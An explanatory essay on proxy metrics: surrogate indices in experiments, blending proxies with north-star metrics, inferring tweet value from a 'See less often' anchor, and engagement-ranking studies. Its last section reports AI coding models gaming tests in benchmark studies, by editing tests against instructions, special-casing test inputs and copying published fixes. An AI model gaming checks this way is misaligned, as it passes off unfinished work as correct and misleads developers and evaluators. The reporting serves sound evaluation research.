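Suppose that half of a service's users are casual and half are loyal, and that a new feed pleases the first group and puts off the second. Casual users watch three hours more a month, and each extra hour raises their chance of staying by one percentage point. Loyal users watch one hour less, and for them each hour is worth five points. Then

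average change in viewing = (3 − 1) / 2 = +1 hour,

average change in retention = (3 × 1 − 1 × 5) / 2 = −1 point.

The feed increases viewing, and more viewing makes every user more likely to stay, yet the company loses subscribers. An index that included each user's type among the characteristics X would correctly predict this loss, because it would assign a different value to an hour of viewing for each group. An index based on viewing alone would assign a positive value to the extra hour and predict a gain in subscribers. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how hidden differences between users can produce this outcome, in which overall engagement rises and retention falls.

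Randomisation does not remove such differences, because the experimenter randomises the treatment and not the short-term measure. Suppose two people each found work in four of the first six quarters, one after job training and one without it. The untrained person did so without help, and so is probably more able or motivated and has better prospects. Among people with the same early record, training is therefore associated with worse prospects even if it harmed nobody, which violates surrogacy. Ability also explains part of the association between early employment and later outcomes in the historical data. The index treats that part as an effect of early employment, so it tends to overstate the programme's long-term benefit.

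Sign reversals seem to be uncommon. Sigerson and colleagues cite an analysis of 200 Netflix tests in which the launch decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months 95% of the time. Most workshop participants didn't consider reversals a common problem and thought the literature exaggerates them because they are interesting. They expected reversals mainly in aggressive charging in games, in pricing experiments, and in changes to the content-quality signals used in ranking.

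In both content cases, plausible early results later reversed, which the companies discovered because they kept the experiments running. Facebook removed several quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users, including one that demoted clickbait. After a month, these users were more active by most measures, with impressions up by about 0.4%. After two years, they were less active than other users. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it exceeded that of the comparison group.

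The reassuring figures come from a selective set of tests. Teams usually end a test early when its effects are very large, especially if they are bad, and the tests they continue for months are often their most important launches. Sigerson and colleagues therefore say that there is little systematic public evidence on how effects develop over time.

Participants also found it hard to improve on the simplest surrogate, the early value of the north star itself (daily active users in week one as a guide to daily active users in month six). They judged surrogates mostly by whether they led to the same launch decision as the north star, which is an easier test than predicting the size of an effect. Managers can understand why an early value of the north star moved, and participants distrusted elaborate indices whose movements nobody could explain. But an early value isn't always available. Few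 people book a holiday during a two-week test, for instance, so a travel company needs other signs of interest.

### Two repairs from 2026

Hung and Chen assume that the analyst cannot observe the hidden trait but has two kinds of noisy evidence about it. They call these proxies, meaning indirect measures of a person's ability or motivation rather than substitutes for the outcome. The first kind, W, such as test scores from before the training, must be unrelated to the treatment and the short-term measures except through the trait and the known characteristics. The second kind, Z, must give no further information about the long-term outcome once the analyst accounts for the trait, the short-term measures and the known characteristics. A survey of job-search confidence after the training might qualify.

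With both kinds, the analyst can separate the part of the long-term outcome that early employment causes from the part that ability explains. One method uses the historical data to estimate a function of W, S and X that fills in the missing outcome in the experiment. Another reweights the historical data to resemble the experiment. Hung and Chen combine these methods so that the estimate remains valid if some of the models are wrong. When applied to Job Corps, an American training programme, the combined method closely matched the experimental results in designs where the standard index was biased.

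The correction addresses only hidden traits. Hung and Chen still assume that the treatment affects the outcome only through the short-term measures, and that people with the same measures, characteristics and hidden trait have the same prospects in both datasets. A rival service that attracts keen viewers would make the corrected index inaccurate, as it did the original.

Large platforms can also use their archives of finished experiments. Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, treat each past experiment as a single observation. Their Experiment Reservoir Surrogate finds past experiments whose daily treatment effects resembled those of the new one in its first weeks. It fits a regression to those matches alone, predicting the late effect from the early effects, and applies it to the new experiment. They use data from 196 experiments at the delivery platform DoorDash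 to predict the effect on day 55 from the first 20 days.

Because the method uses treatment effects, it can learn how a feature's effect typically grows or fades while the feature stays in place. A busy season that raises orders equally in both groups cancels out. In the DoorDash data, treatment effects were generally much less volatile than outcomes. Adding the control group's outcomes did not improve the prediction by a statistically significant amount (p = 0.36), though this is only weak evidence that they carry no information. Hartog and colleagues report that the method predicted long-term effects better than the alternatives they tried.

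The method still requires comparability, but between experiments instead of users, since it assumes that past and new experiments are independent draws from one population. Matching relaxes this assumption only if the archive contains similar experiments. Two changes can also produce similar early effects for different reasons, and the workshop's participants warned that an index learned from notification experiments could badly mislead a team testing a ranking. Hartog and colleagues allow for matching on further information, such as the region or the type of metric.

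Noise also distorts any regression of late effects on early ones. If the treatment group happens to contain more enthusiastic users, both effects will look high. Sigerson and colleagues recommend checking for this with sham experiments, in which analysts reshuffle the group labels so that no true effect exists. The early and late "effects" in these sham experiments are still strongly related. One remedy is to split every experiment in two and take the early effects from one half and the late effects from the other. However, this requires more detailed records than the single daily average per group that makes the method easy to use.

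### A north star that is visible but too noisy

When a subscription service tests a change to its recommendations, it knows exactly who has cancelled by the end of the test. But the change usually has a tiny effect on cancellations, so in most tests the estimate of that effect is mainly noise. Clicks respond much more and often give a clear result, but the team doesn't trust them the way it trusts cancellations.

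In *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics*, first circulated in 2023, Google researchers Zito, Greaves and colleagues (2025) measured this trade-off for 70 metrics in more than 300 experiments on a large recommendation system. They define a metric's *sensitivity* as the share of experiments in which it shows a statistically significant effect. Its *directionality* is the correlation, across experiments, between the short-term effect on the metric and the long-term effect on the north star, daily active users. More sensitive metrics tended to have lower directionality. The early value of the north star had the highest directionality and the lowest sensitivity.

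They then searched for weighted sums of metrics on the Pareto frontier, where sensitivity can rise only if directionality falls. They chose one as the proxy and applied it to over 500 related experiments in the following six months. It was 8.5 times as sensitive as the short-term north star. When the long-term north star showed a significant effect, the proxy also did in 72% of cases, compared with about 40% for the short-term north star. The proxy and the long-term north star never showed significant effects in opposite directions in these experiments, and Zito and colleagues report a rate of under 1% for such conflicts in their other analyses.

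These are large gains, but "long-term" here means the last seven days of a 30-day experiment, which would have been too short to expose Facebook's clickbait problem. To guard against drift, Zito and colleagues refit the weights every five to six months. They also recommend excluding one group of users from all launches that relied on the proxy, so the company can measure the launches' combined effect.

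Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, put alignment and noise into one formula. They define *proxy quality* as the correlation between the effect that a team measures on the proxy and the true effect on the north star:

quality = r / √(1 + noise / signal).

Here r is the correlation between the true effects on the proxy and on the slow outcome, "noise" is the sampling variance of the measured proxy effect, and "signal" is the variance of the true proxy effects across experiments. The best proxy depends on the size of the test. Suppose one proxy is well aligned but noisy, with r = 0.8 and a noise-to-signal ratio of 3, and another is less aligned but steadier, with r = 0.5 and a ratio of 0.25. Their qualities are 0.40 and 0.45, so the steadier proxy is better. With ten times as many users, both ratios fall to a tenth of their earlier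 values, the qualities become 0.70 and 0.49, and the well-aligned proxy is better.

The same formula gives weights for combining several proxies, and it does not give high weights to both of two metrics that largely duplicate each other. In 307 experiments on a recommendation system, the combination of three proxies picked by experts reached a quality of 0.302 on held-out tests, compared with 0.279 for an earlier method of combining them and 0.258 for the best single proxy. About half of the improvement over a single proxy therefore came from combining metrics at all, and the rest from the new weights. The method assumes that past and future experiments come from one stable distribution, and Tripuraneni and colleagues acknowledge that it may not suit settings that change a lot.

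### Blending the proxy with the north star

If the team can measure the north star, however noisily, it doesn't have to choose between the two metrics. The basic logic is that of averaging two estimates of one quantity. Suppose that the proxy predicts the effect on the north star with an error variance of 1, and that the direct measurement has a sampling variance of 4. If the errors are independent and average out to zero, the most precise combination weights each estimate by the inverse of its variance:

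weight on the north star = (1/4) / (1/1 + 1/4) = 0.2.

With 16 times as many users, the sampling variance of the direct measurement falls to 0.25. If the proxy's error comes from an imperfect link to the north star, it stays at 1, because adding users doesn't improve that link. The weight on the north star then becomes 4 / (1 + 4) = 0.8.

Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, derives a rule of this kind for launch decisions at Netflix. The blended score is

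a × (effect on the proxy) + (1 − a) × (effect on the north star),

and the team launches the change if the score is significantly above zero. The weights should maximise the total benefit to the north star from all the changes that the team launches. For reasonably large tests, the best weights are approximately proportional to

(Σ + (1 + z²) × 2Ω/n)⁻¹ Γ.

The matrix Σ describes how the true effects on the two metrics vary together across experiments, and Ω describes the noise from individual users. Each group has n users, and z is the significance threshold. Γ lists how strongly the true effect on each metric varies with the true effect on the north star. Γ is a column of Σ, so as n grows and the noise term vanishes, the weight on the proxy approaches zero and the weight on the north star approaches one. A stricter threshold enlarges the noise term and usually favours the proxy.

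Chou applied the rule to 15 tests at Netflix with 50 treatment groups. The north star was an outcome he calls plays, and the proxy was clicks, which come before plays and are less closely tied to long-term engagement. About 60% of the treatment groups had a significant effect on clicks and about 25% on plays. At the median size of about 5 million users per group, the rule puts 52% of the weight on clicks and 48% on plays. Below about 2 million it uses clicks alone, and at 25 million it puts roughly 90% of the weight on plays. The blend had the highest expected return at every size in this range. Clicks alone beat plays alone throughout the range, so a team in this programme with only one metric should have used clicks, even though they were the less trusted metric.

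The weights multiply effects measured in different units, so a larger weight doesn't necessarily mean a larger influence on the score. In Chou's simulations, a typical true effect on the proxy is ten times as large as one on the north star. With his settings and 5,000 users per group, the formula gives the north star 63% of the weight, but the proxy would still account for most of the variation in the score.

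The simulations also show how often a team that never gives up its proxy would approve changes that have no true effect on the north star. If the team tested the north star itself, it would wrongly approve 5% of these changes, whatever the number of users. If it tests the proxy, it approves more of them, and the error rate rises with the number of users. This happens because the two metrics are imperfectly aligned, so most of these changes do have some effect on the proxy, and a larger test detects that effect more reliably. With unlimited data, the team would approve about half of the changes, those that happen to raise the proxy.

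### When the past understates the proxy's error

All these weights depend on an estimate of how far the proxy and the north star have diverged in past experiments. The estimate will be too small if a new experiment can make them diverge in ways that the old ones did not, as might happen when a team tests a new kind of feature or when users change. Using the proxy for launch decisions also gives teams a reason to devise changes that raise the proxy, as with the weekly notifications. Chou assumes that experiments are independent draws from a single distribution, which excludes all three cases.

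To see the loss of accuracy in the inverse-variance example, suppose that the proxy's true error variance has risen from 1 to 9 but the team still uses 1. The table gives the expected squared error of each estimate.

| Test | Weight on the north star | Error the team expects from the blend | Actual error of the blend | Error of the north star alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original size | 0.2 | 0.80 | 5.92 | 4.00 |
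| 16 times larger | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.25 |

In both tests, the blend is now worse than the north star alone. The absolute loss is smaller in the larger test because its blend gives the proxy less weight. But the proxy also has less to add in the larger test, so it takes less deterioration to make the blend not worthwhile. This happens once the proxy's error variance exceeds 2.25 in the larger test, compared with 6 in the smaller one.

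A team that measures both metrics can sometimes detect the problem. It can compare the proxy's prediction with the direct measurement and investigate any difference so large that it would arise less than 5% of the time if its assumptions were right. If errors are normally distributed, this check would catch the problem in about 22% of tests of the original size and 47% of the larger ones. A single small test would therefore probably miss it, but a run of tests should reveal it.

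If the north star lies in the future, the team has nothing to compare, and can only make its uncertainty more honest. Wilkins-Reeves, Darmon and Sinha (2026), in *Estimate Level Adjustment For Inference With Proxies Under Random Distribution Shifts*, propose a way to do this at Meta. They treat the difference between the proxy and the primary metric as a random quantity that varies from one experiment to the next, with mean ρ and variance γ², and they estimate both from past experiments. The adjusted 95% interval is

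proxy estimate − ρ ± 1.96 × √(σ² + γ²),

where σ² is the ordinary sampling variance of the proxy estimate. If σ is 1 and γ is 2, the margin grows from 1.96 to 4.38. Recruiting more users reduces σ but not γ, so beyond some point a larger test no longer narrows the interval. In simulations, unadjusted intervals could become less reliable as samples grew, because they shrank around a biased estimate.

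Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues used a collection of real experiments with a slow outcome. They left out one experiment at a time, built an interval for it from the proxy, and checked whether this overlapped with the interval from the outcome itself. Two valid 95% intervals should overlap at least 95% of the time. The unadjusted proxy intervals overlapped in 68% of experiments and the adjusted ones in all of them. But the adjustment also widened the proxy intervals from an average of 1.2 times the width of the outcome intervals to 2.9 times, so many decisions that had looked clear would have become uncertain. Overlap is also a lenient test, since two intervals can overlap even when the true effect lies outside one of them.

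The adjustment widens the interval by an amount estimated from past experiments, but it does not improve the proxy. Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot correct for a drastic change in the relation between the two metrics if past experiments contain nothing like it. To detect such a change, a company has to wait for the outcome in at least some experiments. Sigerson and colleagues found no substitute for this, and the workshop's participants thought that even a few long experiments were often worth running, despite the engineering work and the improvements withheld from the control group.

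## Twitter's feed: one strong signal that gives meaning to many weak ones

Twitter (now X) can't learn whether a user valued a particular tweet, however long it waits, whereas a streaming service can wait six months and count the subscribers who stayed. Twitter records clicks, replies and the time people spend on a tweet, but each of these is ambiguous. For example, people reply both to tweets they enjoy and to tweets that make them angry. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli and colleagues infer value from all these behaviours together, using one signal whose meaning the designers are willing to assume. They tested the method on notifications that recommend tweets, a simpler setting than the main feed.

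### A hidden variable and its anchor

Value is a hidden variable V, which is 1 if the user values the tweet and 0 if not. The objective is the probability that V = 1 given everything the user did. The anchor is a button labelled "See less often", which appears beside recommendations in the app's notifications tab. The designers assume that nobody presses it for a tweet they value, so P(V = 1 | button pressed) = 0. They also draw a Bayesian network, a diagram that shows which behaviours depend directly on others. For example, a user has to open a tweet before replying to it.

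The method makes three assumptions about the anchor.

- *It responds to value.* Whatever else users have done, they are more likely, or less likely, to press the button if they value the tweet than if they don't.
- *It has no effect on the other behaviours.* This is plausible because pressing the button is usually the last thing a user does with a recommendation.
- *Its meaning doesn't depend on what led up to it.* A press from someone who read the tweet is as informative as a press from someone who saw only the notification. If the probability of value after a press is exactly zero, this follows automatically.

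An example with invented numbers shows how these assumptions identify value. Suppose users see 20,000 recommended notifications in the tab and value half of them.

First, the designers estimate how often people click on notifications they value and on those they don't. Twitter had sent some notifications at random and let an algorithm choose others. Milli and colleagues assumed that users valued none of the random ones and half of the algorithm's. If users click on 20% of the random notifications and 30% of the algorithm's, the click rate is 20% for unvalued notifications and must be 40% for valued ones, because the average of 20 and 40 is 30. With 10,000 notifications of each kind, users would click on 4,000 valued ones and 2,000 unvalued ones.

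Suppose users pressed the button for 200 of the 6,000 notifications they clicked on. By assumption, all 200 were among the 2,000 they didn't value, so users pressed the button for 10% of the notifications they clicked on but didn't value.

That rate makes it possible to count the unvalued tweets behind any other behaviour. Suppose users replied to 500 tweets and pressed the button for 5 of these. Those 5 should be about 10% of the unvalued tweets that received a reply, so about 50 were unvalued and 450 valued:

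P(V = 1 | reply) = 1 − (5/500) / 0.10 = 0.90.

If users watched a video in 1,000 tweets and pressed the button for 25 of them, the same calculation gives 0.75. If they did both for 200 tweets and pressed the button once, it gives 0.95. The designers don't have to decide how many video views are worth one reply.

The assumption about random notifications is crude, but an error in it may change the estimates only a little. If users valued 10% of them, the estimates would be 0.91 for a reply and 0.78 for a video. A more serious problem, which Milli and colleagues acknowledge, is that an algorithm trained to attract clicks will get more clicks for reasons unrelated to value. The comparison would then overstate how strongly a click indicates value.

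### What the model learned at Twitter

Milli and colleagues fitted the model to three days of data on these notifications. Their simplest version, in which each behaviour depended only on value, produced a "probability" of −1.19 for a click. Such impossible values indicate that the behaviours depend on each other in ways the model leaves out. In the invented example, leaving out the connection between clicking and pressing the button would be enough to produce an impossible value. Suppose users also pressed the button for 40 of the notifications they did not click on. A model that ignores clicks would put the press rate for unvalued notifications at 2.4% (240 presses for 10,000 notifications). At that rate, the 200 presses after a click would imply 8,333 unvalued notifications among the 6,000 that users clicked on.

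A second version included every technical prerequisite, such as opening a tweet before replying. It still didn't connect clicking or opening directly to the button, because users could press the button without doing either. The researchers investigated the results and found that people were more likely to press the button after clicking or opening, probably because they needed to know more about the notification first. The full model added an arrow from each behaviour to the button. The table compares the second version with the full model, using a starting probability of 0.5, before the researchers set negative values to zero.

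| Behaviour | Probability of value without the two arrows | Probability of value in the full model |
|---|---|---|
| Turned off notifications to the phone | −0.932 | −0.072 |
| Clicked on the notification in the app | 0.316 | 0.652 |
| Opened it from the phone's home screen | 0.442 | 0.685 |
| Stayed active in the app for long afterwards | 0.157 | 0.719 |
| Watched the video | 0.254 | 0.772 |
| Lingered for more than 6 seconds | 0.264 | 0.802 |
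| Clicked on a link in the tweet | 0.320 | 0.836 |
| Replied | 0.570 | 0.932 |
| Lingered for more than 12 seconds | 0.245 | 0.948 |
| Marked the tweet as a favourite | 0.672 | 0.949 |
| Retweeted | 0.720 | 0.956 |
| Lingered for more than 20 seconds | 0.296 | 0.991 |
| Retweeted with a comment | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Leaving two arrows out of the diagram made most forms of engagement look like evidence against value. In the full model, long activity in the app raised the probability of value to 0.906 if the user had come in through the notification, but only to 0.641 if the user was already in the app and might have stayed for some other reason. A weighted sum of separate behaviours would miss this difference.

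The order of the behaviours is more informative than the levels, which depend on the assumption that users valued half the notifications. The 1.0 in the last row is also less certain than it looks, because the formula gives that value when almost nobody who retweeted with a comment also pressed the button, and both actions are rare.

Milli and colleagues judged the result by five kinds of evidence borrowed from the standards for educational testing, rather than by engagement, because a measure meant to differ from engagement need not agree with it. They asked whether the available behaviours are rich enough to capture value, whether people act for the reasons the designers assume, whether the behaviours relate to each other as expected, whether the measure agrees with outside evidence such as surveys, and whether using it has good consequences. They had already ruled out favourites as an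 anchor by asking why people use them, since people also favourite a tweet to bookmark it or to end a conversation.

They examined only the third kind in detail, and their test was partly circular. They expected most behaviours to raise the probability of value and added the missing arrows after a model violated that expectation, so the full model's agreement with it is weak confirmation. Asking users in a survey which notifications they valued would have been a stronger test.

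### When the interface or the users change

Fixed weights become outdated when a platform changes. After Twitter began to play videos automatically, watching one presumably showed less interest than before. The anchor method can adjust to this even if no one notices the change, because in new data, people who had "watched" a video would press the button more often. But like the surrogate index, it needs one relation to stay the same, in this case between button presses and value.

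A small change in how people use the button can distort the results. Suppose Twitter makes the button more prominent, and 1% of the users who click on a notification and value it start pressing the button, perhaps to tidy their list. That adds 40 presses to the original 200. If the designers still assume that every press means no value, their estimate for a reply falls from 0.90 to 0.84. Since 0.84 is also a plausible estimate, they would have to ask users why they pressed the button to discover the error.

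The anchor is also sparse. In the example, the estimate for replies rests on five presses, and two more or two fewer would change it to 0.86 or 0.94. Twitter had far more data, but the same problem arises with rare behaviours, new features and small groups of users. Some people never press such buttons, so whatever they do often will look valuable. For example, if the angriest repliers ignore the button, the model will score angry replies as valuable.

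Optimising for inferred value would give writers a reason to exploit the signals behind it. If lingering for 20 seconds is worth 0.991, they benefit from tweets that hold readers that long, even if the readers end up disappointed. A refitted model would lower the value of lingering if those readers pressed the button, but not if they just left. The system would also stop recommending the kinds of tweets that used to attract presses, so the model would have less data to learn from. Continuing to send some notifications at random would help, but would annoy the people who receive them. The 2021 article reports no results from optimising inferred value, so how quickly these problems would develop is unknown.

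### Choosing the weights directly

Most platforms still use weighted sums. X's ranking system predicts 15 actions for each post and combines the predictions by weight, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, a trade-press report on code that X published in 2026. The actions include "not interested", blocking, muting and reporting, so strong negative feedback adds terms to the score but is not used to interpret the other terms.

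Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, ask how a designer should set such weights. In their model, two producers compete for one user's attention. A behaviour is *value-faithful* if the user is more likely to do it with the better item. The best weight for the user is proportional to

value-faithfulness / variance of the prediction.

Suppose a rare "love" reaction has a value-faithfulness of 0.6 and a variance of 4, while a common reaction has a value-faithfulness of 0.2 and a variance of 0.5. Their weights are then in the ratio 0.15 to 0.40, so the common reaction counts for more even though it is less faithful. Netflix's rule favoured clicks over plays in small tests for a similar reason.

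They tested the formula on links from 2017 with at least 100,000 views in a month, drawn from a dataset of about 70 million web links shared on Facebook. As a simplification, they used "love" as the anchor, worth one unit of value, and valued each of the other five reactions at its correlation with "love". They then used one month's weights to rank the next month's links. The formula's weights produced more total value than weights based on faithfulness alone, and more than Facebook's own weights, which counted every emoji reaction five times as much as a like. The top links also contained less misinformation and came from better-quality sites, as judged by fact-checkers and expert ratings. These last two results are more persuasive because the definition of value did not include them. But the test only reordered links that people had already shared, so publishers had no chance to respond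 to the new weights.

In the model, the user's best weights do not depend on how easily producers can manipulate a behaviour, because both producers put in the same effort and their efforts cancel out in the ranking. This result assumes that manipulation does not change an item's quality, which Facebook's experience gives reason to doubt. Leaked documents described by Milli and colleagues linked the high weight on the "angry" reaction to more misinformation and toxicity. European political parties also felt that a change to the algorithm had forced them into more negative messages. If every party turns negative, none gains in the ranking, but users still see a more negative feed. Facebook learned about this effect of its algorithm from internal research and from the producers.

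### What people engage with and what they say they want

A ranking by engagement and a ranking by what users say they want can differ greatly on some subjects and barely on others. In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts each user followed. The users then rated the tweets in random order without being told which set each came from.

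Users wanted the algorithm's tweets slightly more overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they wanted its political tweets less, by 0.18. The tweets it chose expressed more anger (by 0.47) and more hostility towards political opponents (by 0.24). Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform, so time spent did not reveal the problem with political tweets.

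Milli and colleagues also built a third timeline from the tweets each user most wanted to see. It contained less anger and partisanship, but mainly because it left out tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the user's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Breaking ties in favour of non-hostile tweets greatly reduced hostility and avoided the shift towards the user's own side. The timelines drew on only about twenty tweets per person, half chosen by the engagement algorithm, so a platform with a larger pool might get a different result. Even so, a stated preference is an anchor for what one user wants and may be a poor proxy for what is good for society.

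In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the study (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and had no significant effect on well-being. Those who switched were also more likely to follow at least one conservative account (11.7%, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed). Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, which Gauthier and colleagues attribute partly to people continuing to follow the accounts they had found through it. The chronological feed is therefore not a clean baseline for judging an algorithm that people have already used, because the algorithm has influenced which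 accounts appear in it.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments, which used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. The experiment ran for six months around the 2024 American presidential election. It compared the platforms' own rankings with five alternatives, which promoted constructive posts, posts that appeal to both parties, or reliable news. The table gives the average effect of the five alternatives.

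| Measure | Effect |
|---|---|
| Active time on Facebook | −0.37 minutes a day |
| Active time on Reddit | −0.20 minutes a day |
| Active time on X | +0.32 minutes a day |
| Hostility between supporters of the two parties | −0.027 standard deviations |
| Users' ratings of their experience | −0.038 standard deviations |

The effects are small, and the extension worked only on desktop computers. But people used X more under rankings not designed to maximise their time there, and hostility fell even though people rated their experience slightly worse. Adding news and adding posts that defied political stereotypes accounted for most of the decline in ratings. A designer could reach three different conclusions about these rankings by judging them on time, satisfaction or polarisation alone.

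### Surveys as the anchor

Platforms can also ask users directly. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a system that shows a one-question survey to a random sample of people watching short videos, asking them to rate from 1 to 5 how well the video matches their interests. A small model learns to predict the answers from the main system's predictions of likes, watch time and other behaviours, and can then score videos that nobody rated. As with "See less often", a small amount of direct feedback gives meaning to more plentiful signals. But because the company chooses whom to ask, the feedback no longer depends on who happens to press a button. People can still ignore the survey, and Meta reweights the answers to correct for this.

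According to the survey, Meta's earlier rules were right about 48.3% of the videos they identified as matching a user's interests. The new model raised this to 63.2%. In a test with more than ten million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. These are the company's own figures, and the better ratings are unsurprising for a system trained on the same survey. The final ranking still combines several inputs, including the predicted survey answer.

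The wording of the question determines what such an anchor measures. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a study by Meta employees, compared three questions in 18 countries, with between about 59,000 and 76,000 answers to each. Users said whether a video matched their interests, whether it was worth their time, and how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. Answers about returning correlated at 0.58 with those about interests and 0.63 with those about time well spent. These correlations fall outside the article's own confidence intervals, so the figures are best read as rough. The intention to return was more closely related to time well spent for videos about learning or do-it-yourself, and to interests for videos about celebrities and fashion.

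Bakhshi and colleagues prefer the question about returning because it best predicts whether people come back the next day. That makes it a good proxy for retention, but someone who regrets how much time they spend on the platform could truthfully answer "very likely".

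## Coding models trained and graded on passing tests

Coding is the clearest current use of a single anchor metric because developers can check whether a program works by running it and seeing whether it passes its tests. A social media company, by contrast, has to ask users whether a video was worth their time.

### A reward from running the program

*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* replaces the reward model with a verifier. For coding, developers often build the tasks from the history of public software projects. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes an automated pipeline for doing this. The pipeline takes a change that programmers made to fix a reported problem, separates the fix from the tests that came with it, and restores the project to its earlier, faulty state. It keeps the task only if the tests fail on the faulty version and pass on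 the repaired one.

The model reads a description of the problem, looks through the project and edits its files. The verifier runs the tests and gives a reward of 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. Training commonly compares several attempts at the same task. In the simplest version, each attempt counts in proportion to

reward − average reward of all attempts at the task.

If two of eight attempts pass, the average score is 0.25. Training makes the two successful attempts more likely, with a weight of 0.75 each, and the other six less likely, with a weight of 0.25 each.

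Benchmarks grade finished models the same way. SWE-bench, from 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 of these tasks, which engineers checked in 2024, and SWE-bench Pro has 731 longer public tasks. The original human fix, called the *gold patch*, serves as the reference solution. Both training and benchmarks use passing tests as a proxy for software that does what the person who reported the problem wanted.

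The case for this anchor is strong. Once the pipeline exists, a developer can score huge numbers of attempts without paying anyone to read them. The same program normally gets the same result, and a confident explanation cannot turn a failure into a pass. If a score changes, an engineer can look up the tasks responsible and read the failed tests. With only one metric, nobody has to choose weights. Engineers can also find and correct a faulty test, whereas a flaw in a reward model has no single location.

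The Qwen Team found another advantage to running code instead of reading it. Training led to longer and longer code when a model graded web pages from their source code and screenshots, but not when the grade came from operating the page in a browser.

Wang and colleagues note that people often assume passing tests is a signal that resists reward hacking because it is objective. *SWE-ABS* (2026), which proposes a way to strengthen such tests, treats passing them as necessary but not sufficient for correctness, since an incorrect program may also pass. In practice, tests have both accepted incorrect programs and rejected correct ones.

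### Programs that pass without solving the task

On an ordinary benchmark, it can be hard to tell a solution from a shortcut. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removed this ambiguity by altering the tests in two existing benchmarks so that they contradicted the written task. For example, a test demands 3 when the correct answer according to the description is 2. Models were told to follow the description, leave the tests alone and report any that were flawed, so a model that passed must have taken a shortcut.

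GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks with one altered value and 54% of those with two contradictory tests. On short, self-contained problems with one altered value, it passed only 2.9%. Some models edited the tests despite the instructions, and others wrote code that detected a test and returned the expected result.

These rates depend heavily on the conditions and do not measure how often GPT-5 exploits tests in ordinary work. On short problems with contradictory tests, changing the prompt's wording cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%. On the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, letting GPT-5 stop and ask for human help cut its rate from 54% to 9%, but this had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

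Training can make exploitation more common even when the tests stay the same. *Countdown-Code* (2026) followed models through several stages of training in a small environment that allowed exploits, then tested them on a standard set of short Python problems. Exploitation increased in every model. In the worst case, after reinforcement learning, 41% of the solutions that passed the visible tests were confirmed exploits.

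The Qwen Team observed this kind of policy-induced shift during its own training. It used a monitor that examined the commands behind each attempt for shortcuts, such as finding the published fix online. Across three benchmarks, 28.57% of a trained model's attempts passed the tests and triggered the monitor. Late in training, the pass rate could keep rising, which would have looked like progress on its own, while the share of passes without a suspected shortcut fell sharply. An analysis of another version of the model suggests that training encourages shortcuts because they pass more often. Attempts that retrieved an existing solution passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% for all attempts.

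A stronger model can also exploit a loophole that earlier models did not. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) used AI judges to examine passing attempts. They counted an exploit as confirmed only if the record showed how it worked, that the model chose it knowingly, and that it was relevant to the grade. The table gives the share of passed SWE-bench Pro tasks with at least one confirmed exploit.

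| Developer | Earlier model | Later model | Latest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 24% | Fable 5: 73% | Fable 5.1: 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

The latest models exploit tests less than earlier ones, so more capable models do not always exploit tests more. But Luo and colleagues did not standardise the models' access to the internet or to each project's history, which sometimes contained the fix, so their figures cannot separate the effect of better training from that of tighter environments. People found the exploits by examining how models had passed. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding solutions copied from project histories.

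A score may still be unreliable even when evaluators detect the exploits. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, estimates their *time horizon*, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, it tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same software. The time-horizon estimate depended on how METR treated the attempts that involved cheating.

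| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard it | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

No way of scoring a cheating attempt is neutral. Counting it as a failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives credit for finding a flaw in the test, and discarding it left METR without data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust. To judge whether the model was far ahead of others, it relied instead on less direct measures: scores from other benchmarks and the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

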